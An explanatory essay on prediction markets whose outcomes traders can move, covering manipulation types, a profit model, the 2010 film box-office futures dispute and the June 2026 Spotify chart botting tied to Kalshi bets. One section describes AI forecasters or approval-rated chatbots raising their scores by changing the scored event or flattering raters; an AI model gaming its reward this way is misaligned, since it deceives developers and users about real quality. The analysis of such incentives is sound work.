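# Prediction markets whose outcomes traders can move, and what they teach about training AI predictors and reward models

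## How a bet can change the thing it is a bet on

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on events, such as whether a candidate will win, how much snow will fall or what the price of bitcoin will be at noon. An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Economists have studied these markets mainly as forecasting tools, since people with money at stake have a reason to trade on what they know, which moves the price. Most of that work assumes that traders do not affect the event. But someone who has bet on a film's takings, a song's streams or the reading of a single thermometer can deliberately change that number. Developers who train AI systems to forecast events, or to earn high ratings from people, face a version of the same problem.

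Prediction markets have only recently grown to their present size. Exchanges supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator, listed about five new event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, 131 in 2021 and roughly 1,600 in 2025, according to a CFTC notice in the Federal Register (2026).

### Price and settlement

*The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, by the law firm Dechert, describes a hypothetical contract that pays $1 if more than 8 inches of snow fall on New York City on March 15, 2026. One trader buys it from another for 75 cents. If ten inches fall, the buyer makes 25 cents and the seller loses 25 cents. On US exchanges, both sides currently pay in full at the start, so the $1 payout comes from the buyer's 75 cents and the seller's 25 cents.

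People read that $0.75 as a 75% chance of heavy snow. The contract is worth b dollars on average to a trader who puts the chance at b, so traders who think the chance is above 75% have a reason to buy, and those who think it is below 75% have a reason to sell. The price settles where buying and selling balance. Reading the price as a probability is an approximation, but it works fairly well in practice. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, report that on the platform Manifold, events priced near 40% have happened about 40% of the time. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, cite an argument by the economist Charles Manski that traders' average belief can be inferred from a price only to within a wide interval. In their data on election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944, candidates priced above 70 cents on the dollar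 were virtually certain to win.

The reading also assumes that the traders cannot affect the snow. One definition in the Commodity Exchange Act, the statute the CFTC enforces, includes this assumption by covering an occurrence "beyond the control of the parties to the relevant contract".

A contract's resolution source is the published record, instrument or price feed that decides whether it pays. Settlement is the moment and the rule by which the exchange reads that source and pays the winners. The underlying quantity is the thing in the world that the source is meant to measure. Traders can overlook these details. In 2000 the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, offered a contract on the US presidential election that paid on the popular vote. When the television networks called the Electoral College for George W. Bush early in the morning after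 election day, his contract rose to nearly $1, as Rhode and Strumpf recount. It was already apparent that he would lose the popular vote, and the contracts on Al Gore paid instead.

### Four kinds of misconduct

Suppose a contract pays $1 if the electronic counter on a town's footbridge records more than 2,000 crossings on Saturday.

A shopkeeper who wants the council to widen the bridge buys contracts until the price climbs from 30 to 60 cents, hoping that councillors will see the higher price as evidence of demand. This is price manipulation, which means trading to move a contract's price without changing the outcome it settles on, in this case the number of people who cross the bridge.

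A trader who holds contracts pays a running club to jog back and forth over the bridge all afternoon. The crossings are real and the counter records them correctly. This is outcome influence, because the trader has changed the actual number of crossings to win the bet.

Another trader waves a broom in front of the sensor at night. This is source tampering, because it makes the count wrong without changing the number of crossings.

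A clerk at the town hall learns that Saturday's parade will cross the bridge and buys contracts before the town announces the route. The clerk trades on inside information but does not change the crossings or the count.

The line between outcome influence and source tampering depends on what the contract is supposed to measure. The joggers' crossings are genuine if the contract is supposed to measure crossings, but they corrupt the measurement, as the broom did, if it is supposed to measure how much the townspeople need the bridge. Inside information is easier to separate in principle, though writers often conflate it with the other two. *The Challenges Of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (Ledgerwood, Li and Orlov, 2026) notes that inside information can make prices more accurate, but then uses "insider trading" for several things, including changing the outcome of the event. In one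 case of alleged insider trading, described in the Roosevelt Institute's *How Prediction Markets Are Shaping Real-World Events and Eroding Public Trust* (2026), US prosecutors charged a soldier with using confidential military information to bet on the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The alleged winnings came to more than $400,000. The allegation concerns what the soldier knew and does not suggest that the bet brought about the capture.

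### When interference pays

Take a trader who buys n contracts at a price of p dollars each, for a total of np. The trader then spends C on interference, which raises the chance of winning to b. Each contract now pays $1 with probability b, so the expected payout is nb, and after both costs the expected profit is

n(b − p) − C.

On average, then, interference pays whenever C is less than n(b − p).

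Suppose the trader buys 50,000 contracts at $0.03 each, for $1,500, and can raise the chance of winning to 0.8. The expected payout is $40,000, so the trader could spend up to $38,500 on interference without expecting a loss. If the interference costs $10,000, the expected profit is $28,500, with an 80% chance of making $38,500 and a 20% chance of losing $11,500.

The most a trader can profitably spend on interference depends heavily on the purchase price. If the same contracts cost $0.70, the stake would be $35,000 and that maximum would be $5,000. Interference is therefore most attractive when a trader can turn a long shot into a near certainty.

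A trader who already holds the contracts has spent the purchase money whether or not they interfere, so their decision depends on how far interference would raise the chance of winning above a, the chance without it. Interference is profitable if C is less than n(b − a), which is the same condition as before if the price was accurate and p equals a. A trader who made an honest bet can therefore acquire a motive to interfere later.

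A trader can also change an outcome by giving up income, rather than by paying a bribe or buying something. Ledgerwood and colleagues imagine a basketball player whose team pays him $50,000 for scoring 20 points or more in a game, and who buys a contract that pays if he falls short. If the contract would bring him less than $50,000, he still does better by reaching 20 points, and the contract insures him against a bad night. At exactly $50,000 he is indifferent, and above it he does better by falling short. (They subtract the contract's price from his payoff, but he has already paid that price, so the full payout is the figure to compare with the bonus.) Nobody on the court will stop him, because his teammates cannot make him score and his opponents benefit when he doesn't.

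A thin market is one with so little trading that a modest order moves the price. Thinness can make moving the outcome more or less profitable, depending on which market is thin. If the underlying market is thin, C is low. For example, a few hundred extra ticket sales might change an obscure film's ranking but would make little difference to a hit's. If the market for the contract itself is thin, n is low because the trader's own buying raises p.

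The simple form of Manifold's pricing rule that Rasooly and Rozzi set out shows how quickly this happens. An automated market maker holds a stock of Yes contracts and a stock of No contracts, and the price of Yes equals the No stock's share of the total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the stocks are 9,700 Yes and 300 No, so Yes costs 3 cents. Our trader pays in $1,500. The market maker turns the money into 1,500 contracts of each kind, since a Yes and a No together always pay exactly $1, and adds them to its stocks. It then gives the trader Yes contracts until the product of the two stocks is back to what it was before the trade. The trader receives 9,583 contracts instead of 50,000, at an average price of almost 16 cents, and the next buyer faces a price of 53 cents. With b still at 0.8, the most it is worth spending on interference has dropped from $38,500 to about $6,170. If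 the trader keeps buying until the price reaches 80 cents, that figure rises only to about $6,455.

The ideal target is therefore a heavily traded contract on something that is itself lightly traded. Exchanges used to have rules that limited n. The Iowa market limited each participant to $500, and PredictIt, a later political exchange, limited each to a few thousand dollars per market. But *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kalshi, one of the two largest current platforms, announced in 2024 that it could accommodate single trades of up to $100 million.

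### Why pushed prices worried economists so little

Most research on manipulation in prediction markets concerns price manipulation, and for years its results were reassuring. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds a manipulator who cares where the price ends up to a standard model of trading. If the other traders are unsure which price the manipulator wants, the average target has no effect on the market price. More uncertainty about the target can even make the price more accurate, because it raises the returns to informed trading. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes manipulators as essentially noise traders, whose orders are unrelated to the contract's value. Informed traders can profit at their expense, and so have more reason to take part.

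Rhode and Strumpf tested how long a deliberate push on prices lasts. During the 2000 campaign, one of them placed 11 planned trades on the Iowa market late in the evening, when few others were watching. A digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index determined which party to back, so the trades carried no information. They came to $3,116, about 2% of the market's total volume. Returns on the targeted contracts rose by 4% in the first half hour. Half of that rise disappeared within two hours, and all of it within twelve. When trades hit two related Iowa markets at once, as an insider's might, the effect took about a day to wear off.

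Rhode and Strumpf also studied a cruder attack by someone else. On October 15, 2004, a single trader on the exchange TradeSports drove the contract on Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Within minutes of the last sale, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rhode and Strumpf estimate that buying the contracts back at once would have cost the trader more than a tenth of the investment. The trades may still have been cheap publicity, since they took about $20,000 and earned wide press coverage when a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* cost ten times as much.

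In a much larger experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi found that the effects of pushing a market's price had only partly faded after 60 days. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets on Manifold to have their price pushed up by 5 percentage points, pushed down by 5 points or left alone. This opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the two treated groups. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and about 5.6 after 60 days. In markets with more traders than the median, 33% of the push had faded after a week, compared with 17% in those with fewer, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

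At the time, users could redeem Manifold's currency only for donations to charity, so the pair ran a follow-up on 110 markets in a currency redeemable for dollars. They moved prices up or down by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72 a trade. The gap between the prices pushed up and those pushed down shrank over the next six days but did not close.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The Iowa market had about a thousand active investors, while the average Manifold market in the main experiment had 27 traders when its price was pushed. Rasooly and Rozzi also studied only markets where moving the price by 5 points would cost about $2 or less, and they suggest that a change of that size was small enough to look plausible. In their model, a push lasts longer when other traders treat the price as evidence and revise their beliefs towards it. Similarly, in simulations by Smart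 and colleagues, large biased bettors move the price more, and for longer, when other bettors follow the herd. Together, these results suggest that a pushed price recovers in busy markets but may not in quiet ones.

Neither experiment bears on outcome influence, because measuring how long a pushed price lasts cannot reveal it. A pushed price falls back because it is wrong, and traders who know better can make money by betting against it. But when someone has made the event more likely, a higher price is correct. Anyone who sells a contract for 60 cents when it has an 80% chance of paying $1 loses 20 cents on average, so well-informed traders will join the buying. The interfering trader collects at settlement and would prefer that the price not move until they have finished buying.

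In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) gave what they believed to be the first formal analysis of this problem. They imagine a firm that lets its staff bet on whether a project will meet its deadline. In the model, everyone who bets puts effort into making their bet come true, either by helping the project succeed or by delaying it. Some of this effort is wasted because the two sides work against each other. But their efforts usually don't cancel completely, so the market changes the odds that management wanted to learn from it.

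The Commodity Exchange Act (govinfo) and the regulation that repeats it, *Core Principle 3* (eCFR), require an exchange to list "only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation". Neither distinguishes manipulating a contract's price from manipulating the event it is a bet on. In a March 2026 Federal Register notice, the CFTC was still asking the public how to decide which event contracts fail this requirement.

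### The trader's position without a trader

An AI system can be in the trader's position without owning a contract. Suppose a developer trains a model to forecast and scores each forecast against what later happens. The score takes the place of the payout. If the model can also send messages or place orders, or if people act on its published forecasts, the event becomes an influenceable target, meaning a quantity that is used to score a system and that the system can change. Human ratings can also be such a target. A chatbot rewarded for approval can raise its ratings with better answers or with flattery, and the ratings alone may not show which it used. The system needs neither a desire for money nor a plan, because training reinforces outputs that scored well, however they did so. C may be close to zero, since a developer who counts only the score doesn't penalize the system for side effects.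 How often real systems find such ways to raise their scores is an empirical question. The closest human parallel is the staff in Ottaviani and Sørensen's firm, who bet on the deadline of a project they can speed up or delay.

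## Film box-office futures: approved and banned in 2010

In 2010 two American exchanges applied to list contracts on the box-office takings of individual films. The CFTC approved both applications in June, but Congress outlawed such contracts in July, before anyone had traded one. The case therefore provides no evidence of how traders behave. But the exchanges, the studios and the regulator had to argue in public about who could move a film's takings, and the proposed terms are detailed enough to work out when doing so would have been profitable.

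### The contracts

Media Derivatives (MDEX) proposed contracts on the opening-weekend box office of the film *Takers*. Cantor Futures Exchange, part of the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, proposed one on the box office of *The Expendables* over its first four weeks. In *Statement of Richard Shilts, Director, Division of Market Oversight*, Shilts (2010) explained to the CFTC's commissioners how each contract would work.

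MDEX's binary option was an event contract that would pay $5,000 if a film's opening weekend brought in more than a stated sum, called the strike, and nothing otherwise. The strikes for *Takers* were $20 million, $40 million, $60 million and $80 million. At a price of 30 cents on the dollar, a buyer would pay $1,500 for a chance to receive $5,000.

MDEX's collared future would pay $50 for every $1 million a film took at the box office. Someone who bought when traders expected $25 million would pay $1,250. If the film took $20 million, the buyer would get back $1,000 and lose $250. If it took $30 million, the buyer would gain $250. The "collar" was a floor and a cap on the takings counted, set at zero and $100 million for *Takers*. It fixed the most that either side could lose, so both could put up the money in advance.

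Both MDEX contracts would start trading about four weeks before the film's release, stop the day before it, and settle on the Thursday after the opening weekend.

Cantor's contract was also proportional, but much smaller. It would be worth $1 for every $1 million the film took in four weeks, so the contract for a film that took $100 million would settle at $100. According to The Ringer's *Box Office Bomb* (2018), Cantor planned to cover wide releases, which it defined as films playing in at least 650 theatres.

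Both exchanges planned to settle their contracts on figures published by Rentrak, a company that collected ticket sales data from theatres and had no stake in any film. Most theatres sent Rentrak their sales electronically. The film's distributor, which had a large interest in the total, contacted the remaining theatres, added their receipts to Rentrak's data and sent the total back to Rentrak for publication. As a safeguard, the exchanges planned to compare the total with Rentrak's raw data, which usually made up about 98% of it.

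The transcript of the CFTC's May 19 hearing, *Public Meeting to Consider the Trading of Contracts* (2010), gives an electronic figure of $156.7 million for *Iron Man 2* and a studio figure of $159.2 million, a difference of 1.5%. Cantor's president, Richard Jaycobs, said that Cantor's own estimates of the full total differed from the studios' by about 0.13% on average. A commissioner asked why Cantor had not used the electronic figure. "We wanted to make friends with the MPAA," Jaycobs replied, referring to the Motion Picture Association of America, which represents the major studios. Studios like to announce the larger number. Jaycobs offered to switch to the electronic figure if the studios' totals proved unreliable.

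### Who could move the takings

The MPAA joined independent producers, directors, film crews and theatre owners in opposing the contracts. Their fullest argument is in the Independent Film & Television Alliance's *Application Of Media Derivatives, Inc. For Approval Of Binary Options* (2010), a letter the coalition sent to the CFTC on May 11.

The coalition argued that a few people have a lot of control over a film's opening weekend. During the four weeks of trading, a distributor's employee could add or cut theatres or change the marketing budget. Marketing changes could generally take effect within a day. A theatre chain's employee could move the film to a larger or smaller screen. All of these would be outcome influence. Theatre staff could also misreport sales to Rentrak, which would be source tampering.

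Outsiders could spread rumours that a film was bad, and the coalition thought these would be impossible to trace or prosecute because they would mostly be opinions. Someone who stole a copy before release could also bet on low takings by selling contracts short, then post the film online.

Most of these methods lower takings. The coalition did not estimate what any of them would cost or earn, and its letter omits the most direct way to raise takings, which is to buy tickets in bulk.

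At the hearing, Schuyler Moore, a film-finance lawyer who supported the contracts, said that a studio trying to raise a film's takings is only doing its job. He said no studio would sink its own film, because it would lose money and goodwill and its shares would fall in value. Alice Neuhauser, another supporter, who had managed the financing of many films, said that trying to sink a $150 million film is "how you lose a job".

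Those replies are strong if the studio acts as a single body, but the coalition also worried about individual employees. An employee who quietly cuts the number of theatres bears almost none of the studio's loss and keeps all the winnings from a secret bet. The exchanges tried to address this with trading restrictions. MDEX required any studio that used its contracts to separate its traders from the people working on the film, and Rentrak agreed to bar its own staff from trading the contracts. Cantor did not let distributors trade on their own films. Jaycobs said that Cantor would watch for anyone who held a short position, directly or indirectly, and then harmed the film. He said such events were "very easily surveilled".

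Commissioner Michael Dunn asked whether a studio might use the contracts to sink a rival's film. MDEX's head, Robert Swagger, answered that the contracts were too small for this to make economic sense. He said many groups would have to work together, and someone would have to take the other side of the bet. Dunn asked whether that assumed a widely traded contract, and Swagger said it did. Michael Burns, of the studio Lionsgate, thought a studio would have to disclose such a bet and would find it very hard to explain.

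Jaycobs also pointed to the number of people involved. A film that takes $50 million sells 5 to 10 million tickets, depending on the ticket price, and each sale depends on someone deciding to go. He said marketing could influence those decisions, but anyone who tried to control them would be easy to catch. The representative of film crews and directors replied that smaller films would be easier to manipulate, an argument the Directors Guild of America also published. Jaycobs's argument is good for a film's total takings but much weaker for a binary option, because a trader who holds one needs to supply only the difference between the total and the strike.

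The two sides also disagreed about whether the price could change attendance. Robert Pisano, the MPAA's interim head, said that press reports of bets against a film would become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore thought the studios' real fear was that theatres would not book a film that was trading badly and the public would not go to see it. He replied that the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market in films, had run since 1995 without affecting any film's attendance, but he offered no data, and a real-money market might attract more attention. Pisano conceded that a studio might advertise a high price. If audiences responded, a trader could raise a film's takings by buying contracts on it, and price manipulation would become a way to influence the outcome.

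### Whether the figures were reliable

The Independent Film & Television Alliance and its partners pointed out that Rentrak's own terms of use said its data were not intended for "making investment decisions". They also attached a recent example of an early figure changing. On a Sunday in April 2010, Fox estimated that *Date Night* had taken $27.1 million in its opening weekend. The next day it cut the figure to $25.2 million, and the film lost first place to *Clash of the Titans*. That correction would have come in time for a Thursday settlement, but the coalition noted that studios made such corrections voluntarily and could have made them later.

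The exchanges' supporters answered that the film industry already based payments on these numbers. Clark Hallren, a former film banker at JP Morgan, testified that television channels used box-office figures to decide what to pay for films, and that rival studios questioned any total that looked too high. Moore added that studios also based bonuses for actors and other talent on the figures. Jaycobs had looked for lawsuits over the figures and found none, although the industry was "filled with litigation" about accounting.

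This is fairly good evidence that the reported totals matched actual sales. It does not help detect bulk buying, because those sales would be real too and the studio's total would still match Rentrak's raw data.

### What a full position could pay

The main safeguard against traders influencing box-office results was the position limit, a cap on how many contracts one trader could hold. MDEX first proposed a limit of 25,000 contracts and later reduced it to 5,000. Cantor, whose contracts were much smaller, proposed a limit of 10,000. The table shows how much a buyer holding the maximum would gain from an extra $1 million in ticket sales.

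| Contract | Position limit | Gain from an extra $1 million of takings |
|---|---|---|
| Cantor future | 10,000 | $10,000 |
| MDEX collared future, revised limit | 5,000 | $250,000 |
| MDEX collared future, first limit | 25,000 | $1.25 million |
| MDEX binary option, revised limit | 5,000 | $25 million if takings cross the strike, otherwise nothing |

Each dollar spent on tickets adds a dollar to a film's takings. A trader in Cantor's contract would get back one cent for each dollar spent on tickets. Under MDEX's first limit, a trader in its collared future would have got back $1.25 per dollar, enough to make bulk buying profitable. The revised limit cut this to 25 cents. A low enough limit therefore made bulk buying unprofitable for the proportional contracts.

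A trader could still profit from the binary option by buying tickets. Suppose a trader buys 5,000 of the options on *Takers* with a strike of $20 million, at 30 cents on the dollar. The position costs $7.5 million and pays $25 million if it wins. If the film is heading for $19 million, the trader needs just over $1 million in extra sales, or about 100,000 tickets at $10 each. Spread across 2,000 screens, that is about 50 tickets per screen over three days. After paying for the tickets, the trader would make about $16.5 million instead of losing $7.5 million.

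The $25 million payout is more than the weekend's $20 million in ticket sales. In principle, a trader who bought the options for less than 20 cents per dollar of payout could buy every ticket and still make a profit. At MDEX's first limit, the payout would have been $125 million.

The trader could also wait until Sunday to decide whether to buy tickets. Trading would stop before the film opened, but the trader could use Friday's and Saturday's sales to estimate roughly how close the total would be to the strike. This would involve some guesswork. For example, Fox expected *Date Night*'s sales to fall by 34% from Saturday to Sunday, but they fell by 49%.

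Buying tickets to a film would cost its distributor less than it would cost an outsider. Jaycobs said that theatre owners keep roughly half of a film's takings, so the distributor would get about half its money back.

Swagger's claim that the contracts were too small to be worth manipulating is therefore wrong for the binary option, at least on paper. In practice, the trader would need other people to sell all 5,000 options and put up $17.5 million against them. That would be difficult in a new market, since Dunn noted that an estimated 70% to 80% of new futures contracts fail to attract enough trading to last. The CFTC would also receive daily reports on anyone holding 100 or more options at one strike. Holding 99 options would avoid these reports and could still pay $495,000, which might tempt an employee who could change the number of theatres without spending their own money.

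The example is close to what happened. *Takers* opened with about $20.5 million, only $500,000 above the lowest strike. It opened on August 27, a week after the date in MDEX's terms. Under MDEX's rules, if a distributor postponed a film after trading had begun, contracts on the original weekend would settle at zero. Anyone who could delay the release by a week could therefore make every buyer lose, however popular the film was.

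### Why the regulator said yes

The law required the commissioners to approve a contract unless they found that it violated the Commodity Exchange Act. "We have no discretion in this regard," Sommers (2010) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Jill E. Sommers*.

Shilts told the commissioners that, to judge whether contracts like these were readily susceptible to manipulation, staff concentrated on whether the settlement figure was reliable, verifiable, public and timely. Rentrak did well by these criteria because its data were mostly automated, it had no stake in any film, and the industry had relied on its numbers before anyone proposed to trade on them.

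At the hearing he acknowledged that the CFTC could not check every theatre and would have to rely on the reputation and procedures of whoever produced the box-office figures. He compared this with relying on the British Bankers' Association, which published Libor, the interest rate used to settle eurodollar futures, and had "a long history". In 2012 the CFTC fined Barclays $200 million for attempted manipulation and false reporting involving Libor and a related rate, so Libor's long record of use had not shown that it was safe to rely on.

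Shilts was less certain how to treat a studio's power over attendance, and asked whether changing a marketing budget was manipulation or just part of normal business. He also repeated an argument he had heard, that if studios had so much control there would be no flops. But a studio that cannot turn a flop into a hit may still be able to move a film's takings by 5%, which can be enough to change a contract's outcome when the takings are close to its strike.

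On June 14 the CFTC (2010) announced that the *Takers* contracts did not violate the Act. The majority found that they were based on a commodity, were not readily susceptible to manipulation and served a hedging purpose, according to FOW's *Movie futures decision splits the CFTC*. (Hedging means using a contract to offset a loss elsewhere, as an investor in a film might do by betting that it would fail.)

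Two of the five commissioners dissented, largely because they did not think opening-weekend sales were a commodity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal regulators approve investment vehicle to allow box-office futures trading*. One of them, Bart Chilton, also objected to the risk of manipulation. In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton on MDEX Application* (2010), he argued that the studios were the natural users of the contracts and would have "a heavy hand" in the box-office takings that determined the payouts. If the exchanges kept the studios out, he expected too little hedging to justify the market.

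This dilemma arises with any contract on a single company's product, because the people with the most risk to hedge are often those who can change the result. The exchanges' best answer was that outside investors also needed to hedge. Hallren and others at the hearing said these investors had put $14 billion into films since 2004. But when the chairman, Gary Gensler, asked whether any of them already hedged box-office results through private contracts, neither Hallren nor Neuhauser knew of any.

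The CFTC approved Cantor's contract on June 28 (Mondo Visione, *CFTC Approves Domestic Box Office Receipts Futures Contract*, 2010). It had asked for changes to guard against abuse by insiders at the studio or distributor, according to Hedgeweek's *CFTC approves Cantors futures contract Expendables*.

The majority's argument about the contract terms was well supported for Cantor's future, which paid far too little for anyone to profit by buying tickets. The argument was weaker for MDEX's binary option. Staff had examined the reliability of the count much more closely than the profit a trader could make by changing the attendance.

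### The ban

Congress had begun to act before either approval. In April Senator Blanche Lincoln, whose committee oversaw the CFTC, added a ban on movie futures to a derivatives bill, according to a Bloomberg story quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Will the CFTC Allow the Newly Approved Box Office Futures Exchange*. The ban became part of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that followed the 2008 crisis. President Obama signed the act on July 21, two days before MDEX had planned to open trading in *Takers*.

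Dodd-Frank banned these futures by excluding film box-office receipts, and "any index, measure, value, or data related to such receipts", from the Commodity Exchange Act's extremely broad definition of a commodity. Onions are the only other good the definition excludes by name. Congress made the exclusion effective June 1, 2010, before the CFTC had approved either contract, and it is still in force. It settled the legal question without resolving the dispute over manipulation, and it also rules out safer designs, such as a proportional contract with a low limit.

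Betting on films continued elsewhere after the exclusion. In 2010 the Irish exchange Intrade was already taking bets on them from customers outside the United States. More recently Polymarket, a large prediction market whose main exchange operates offshore, has listed contracts on opening weekends and on the year's highest-grossing film. There is no well-documented case of anyone buying tickets to win one of these bets. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since theatres do not know who holds the contracts and a few thousand extra tickets would be hard to notice among millions.

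## Bets on attention: the Spotify chart of June 2026 and contracts on online popularity

Someone trying to change a film's opening weekend by buying tickets would pay about $10 for each one. A Spotify play costs far less, and a program can generate plays without any listener. In late June 2026, more than 500,000 such plays lifted Malcolm Todd's "Earrings" to the top of Spotify's daily US chart, and people who had bet on that result on Kalshi were paid. Spotify then confirmed that the plays were artificial. Nobody has publicly established who paid for them, or whether that person had bet on the song.

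### A bet on a single day

In Kalshi's contract "Who will have a #1 song on Spotify USA in June?", traders could bet for or against each artist separately. According to the listing of the same name in Solflare (2026), a cryptocurrency wallet, an artist's contract paid if the artist was number one on any daily US chart in June. Several news reports, including Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* (2026), instead described a bet on the most-streamed song of the month. That would have been much harder to rig, because the fake plays would have had to outweigh a whole month of listening rather than a single day's.

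"Earrings" had been in the top five for weeks without reaching first place. The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) reports that traders gave it about a 2.5% chance in the week before its jump. A contract bought at 2.5 cents pays 40 times its cost, but The Next Web puts the return at about 20 times, and Benzinga's *Spotify Deleted 500,000 Fake Malcolm Todd Streams* puts it at about 30. Those returns would fit buyers who paid 5 cents or a little over 3 cents, perhaps because their own orders had raised the price.

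*'The Whistleblower' Explains* (Davies, 2026) describes why many traders were willing to bet against long shots. New music usually comes out on Fridays, so the top of the chart tends to be stable after the last Friday of a month. Davies, who trades on music charts, routinely bet against every artist with no realistic chance. He says a couple of hundred thousand dollars bet this way could earn a couple of thousand within days. That is a return of about 1%, so a trader has to be right about 99% of the time to break even. These bets also let somebody planning to rig the chart buy long shots cheaply from traders who thought they were taking almost no risk.

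### From Sunday to Wednesday

Davies's account is the most detailed, but he is not a neutral witness. He lost $4,500 on "Earrings" and wants Kalshi to repay the traders who lost. Garbage Day's *Spotify And Kalshi Are Fighting Over Whether Malcolm Todd Has Fans* reports that he had officially promoted the exchange for years, so he was not a long-standing critic of it.

His suspicions began with two other songs. Spotify publishes each day's chart the next day, and on the evening of Sunday, June 28, Davies was looking at Saturday's figures. "Man I Need" by Olivia Dean and "Janice STFU" by Drake had both risen sharply, although streams normally fall on a Saturday, and all the increase came from the United States. Sunday's figures, published on Monday, showed both songs rising again. Of the roughly 200 songs on both days' charts, 195 had fallen and one was unchanged. The only other songs to rise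 were two smaller new ones.

Davies stood to lose $13,000 if Dean reached first place and $17,000 if Drake did. He looked for someone with the opposite interest on Polymarket, where trades are public because they run on a blockchain. One account held more than 100,000 contracts on Dean and more than 20,000 on Drake. Davies found the same username on Reddit, where its owner had advertised a service for boosting streams four years earlier. He concedes that this did not prove who was inflating the numbers. The evidence also concerns Dean and Drake, while the fake streams that Spotify is known to have removed were of "Earrings".

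On Monday Davies alerted Spotify and sent his evidence to Robert DeNault, Kalshi's head of enforcement. He asked Kalshi to delay paying out until it had investigated. According to the emails Davies published, DeNault promised to look into suspicious trading but wrote that "the main point of contention is with Polymarket, not Kalshi".

Tuesday's update, covering Monday, June 29, put "Earrings" in first place. Its US streams had risen by nearly 70% in a day, taking it from fourth to first. Davies wrote to DeNault again. He pointed out that Polymarket's June contract had not offered a bet on the song, so whoever was profiting was not doing so there. (Polymarket had listed "Earrings" in a contract on one week's chart earlier in June, but Struct's *Will "Make Them Cry* (2026) shows only $728 of trading in it.)

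DeNault replied six hours later that only Spotify could tell whether the streams were genuine, and that others had suggested "some plausible reasons" why they might be. He added that Kalshi saw no evidence of traders "suspiciously benefiting from these numbers". According to Davies, Kalshi paid out minutes after that email.

On Wednesday, July 1, Spotify removed the artificial streams. Davies counted 523,000, without which the song would have been in fourth place on Monday. CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets* (2026) confirms the 70% jump and the Wednesday removal. Kalshi said publicly that it was in touch with Spotify and "actively investigating this matter".

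### How strong the evidence is

Davies also compared the jump with other Sunday-to-Monday changes, according to *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets* (Gil, 2026). He called it an "11.24 sigma event", meaning that it was 11.24 standard deviations from the average, and put the odds of it happening by chance at one in 77 octillion.

Those odds assume that streams follow a bell curve, but they don't as far out as 11.24 standard deviations, because a popular video or a celebrity's endorsement can multiply a song's audience overnight. The year had also had only about 25 Mondays so far, far too few to estimate how often such rare events happen. The calculation shows that something unusual happened, but not that it was fraud.

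The location of the extra streams is better evidence. Garbage Day checked the figures on Kworb, a site that tracks Spotify data, and found a jump of around half a million streams, almost all from the US. Garbage Day's writers found nothing in Todd's online presence or promotion to explain it. Columbia Records had released "Earrings" to US pop radio in April after the song became popular again on TikTok, which helps explain why it was in the top five but not why it gained 70% on one Monday. Spotify, which can see the accounts behind the plays, then confirmed that the streams were artificial.

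The evidence for a link to betting is weaker and depends mostly on one observation. Davies reports that open interest in "Earrings" on Kalshi, the value of traders' unsettled contracts, grew from about $2,000 to over $70,000 in the days before the surge. Open interest in other long shots did not grow like this. People who bought before the surge cannot have been reacting to it. DeNault suggested to Davies that Kalshi's traders might have been copying trades on Polymarket, but Polymarket's June market did not offer a bet on "Earrings" for them to copy.

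Still, some of the buyers may have been gambling on a song that was already close to the top, or following other buyers. Kalshi knows who they were but has not published what it found. Gil writes that there is no definitive evidence that Kalshi traders were responsible, and Complete Music Update notes that Spotify gave no opinion on the cause. The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026) states the botting as fact in its headline, while Semafor's *Prediction market fraud fears grow on suspicious wagers* (2026) more carefully calls it alleged. No outlet suggests that Todd or his team took part.

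The Next Web argues that Kalshi's new safeguards might not have caught the scheme, because the manipulation took place on Spotify and not in Kalshi's own order book. If Davies's figures are correct, this is only partly right, because the unusual buying took place on Kalshi. Either company would have needed the other's records to connect the buyers to the fake streaming.

### What the bet could have paid

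News reports emphasised that the June contract had attracted about $3 million in trading, but that figure covers every artist and counts a contract again each time it changes hands. The amount at stake on "Earrings" was much smaller. If Davies's $70,000 values each contract at its $1 payout, everyone who had bet on the song collected about $70,000 in total.

If one person had bought all of the roughly 68,000 new contracts at an average of 5 cents, they would have spent $3,400 and received $68,000, a profit of $64,600 before paying for the streams. Rigging the chart would therefore have been profitable if the 523,000 streams cost less than about 12 cents each.

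The Fader calls fake streams cheap but gives no price. A rough guide is the older practice of faking streams to collect royalties, which is profitable only if a fake play costs less than its royalty of well under a cent. At a full cent each, the streams would have cost $5,230 and the scheme would have made about $59,000. Half a million plays from one country in one day are probably harder to disguise than plays spread over a longer period, so they may have cost more, but the scheme would still have made money at ten cents each.

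A position limit might not have prevented this. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024), for a similar contract on who tops a given Spotify chart, limits each trader to $25,000 per outcome. If the June contract had the same limit, and Kalshi measured it by payout, one account buying at 5 cents a contract could have made up to $23,750, enough to pay about 4.5 cents for each stream. Limits could protect the proportional film contracts because tickets were expensive, but streams are so cheap that a limit would have to be very low to have the same effect.

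### Why the correction came too late

Spotify subtracted the removed streams from the song's running total. According to Davies, it never revises past daily charts, so the chart for June 29 still has "Earrings" at number one. But The Fader says that Spotify revised its chart rankings, and Gil says that updated charts appeared on Wednesday with the song in fourth place. Kworb's figures cannot settle the disagreement because Kworb does not revise its past records.

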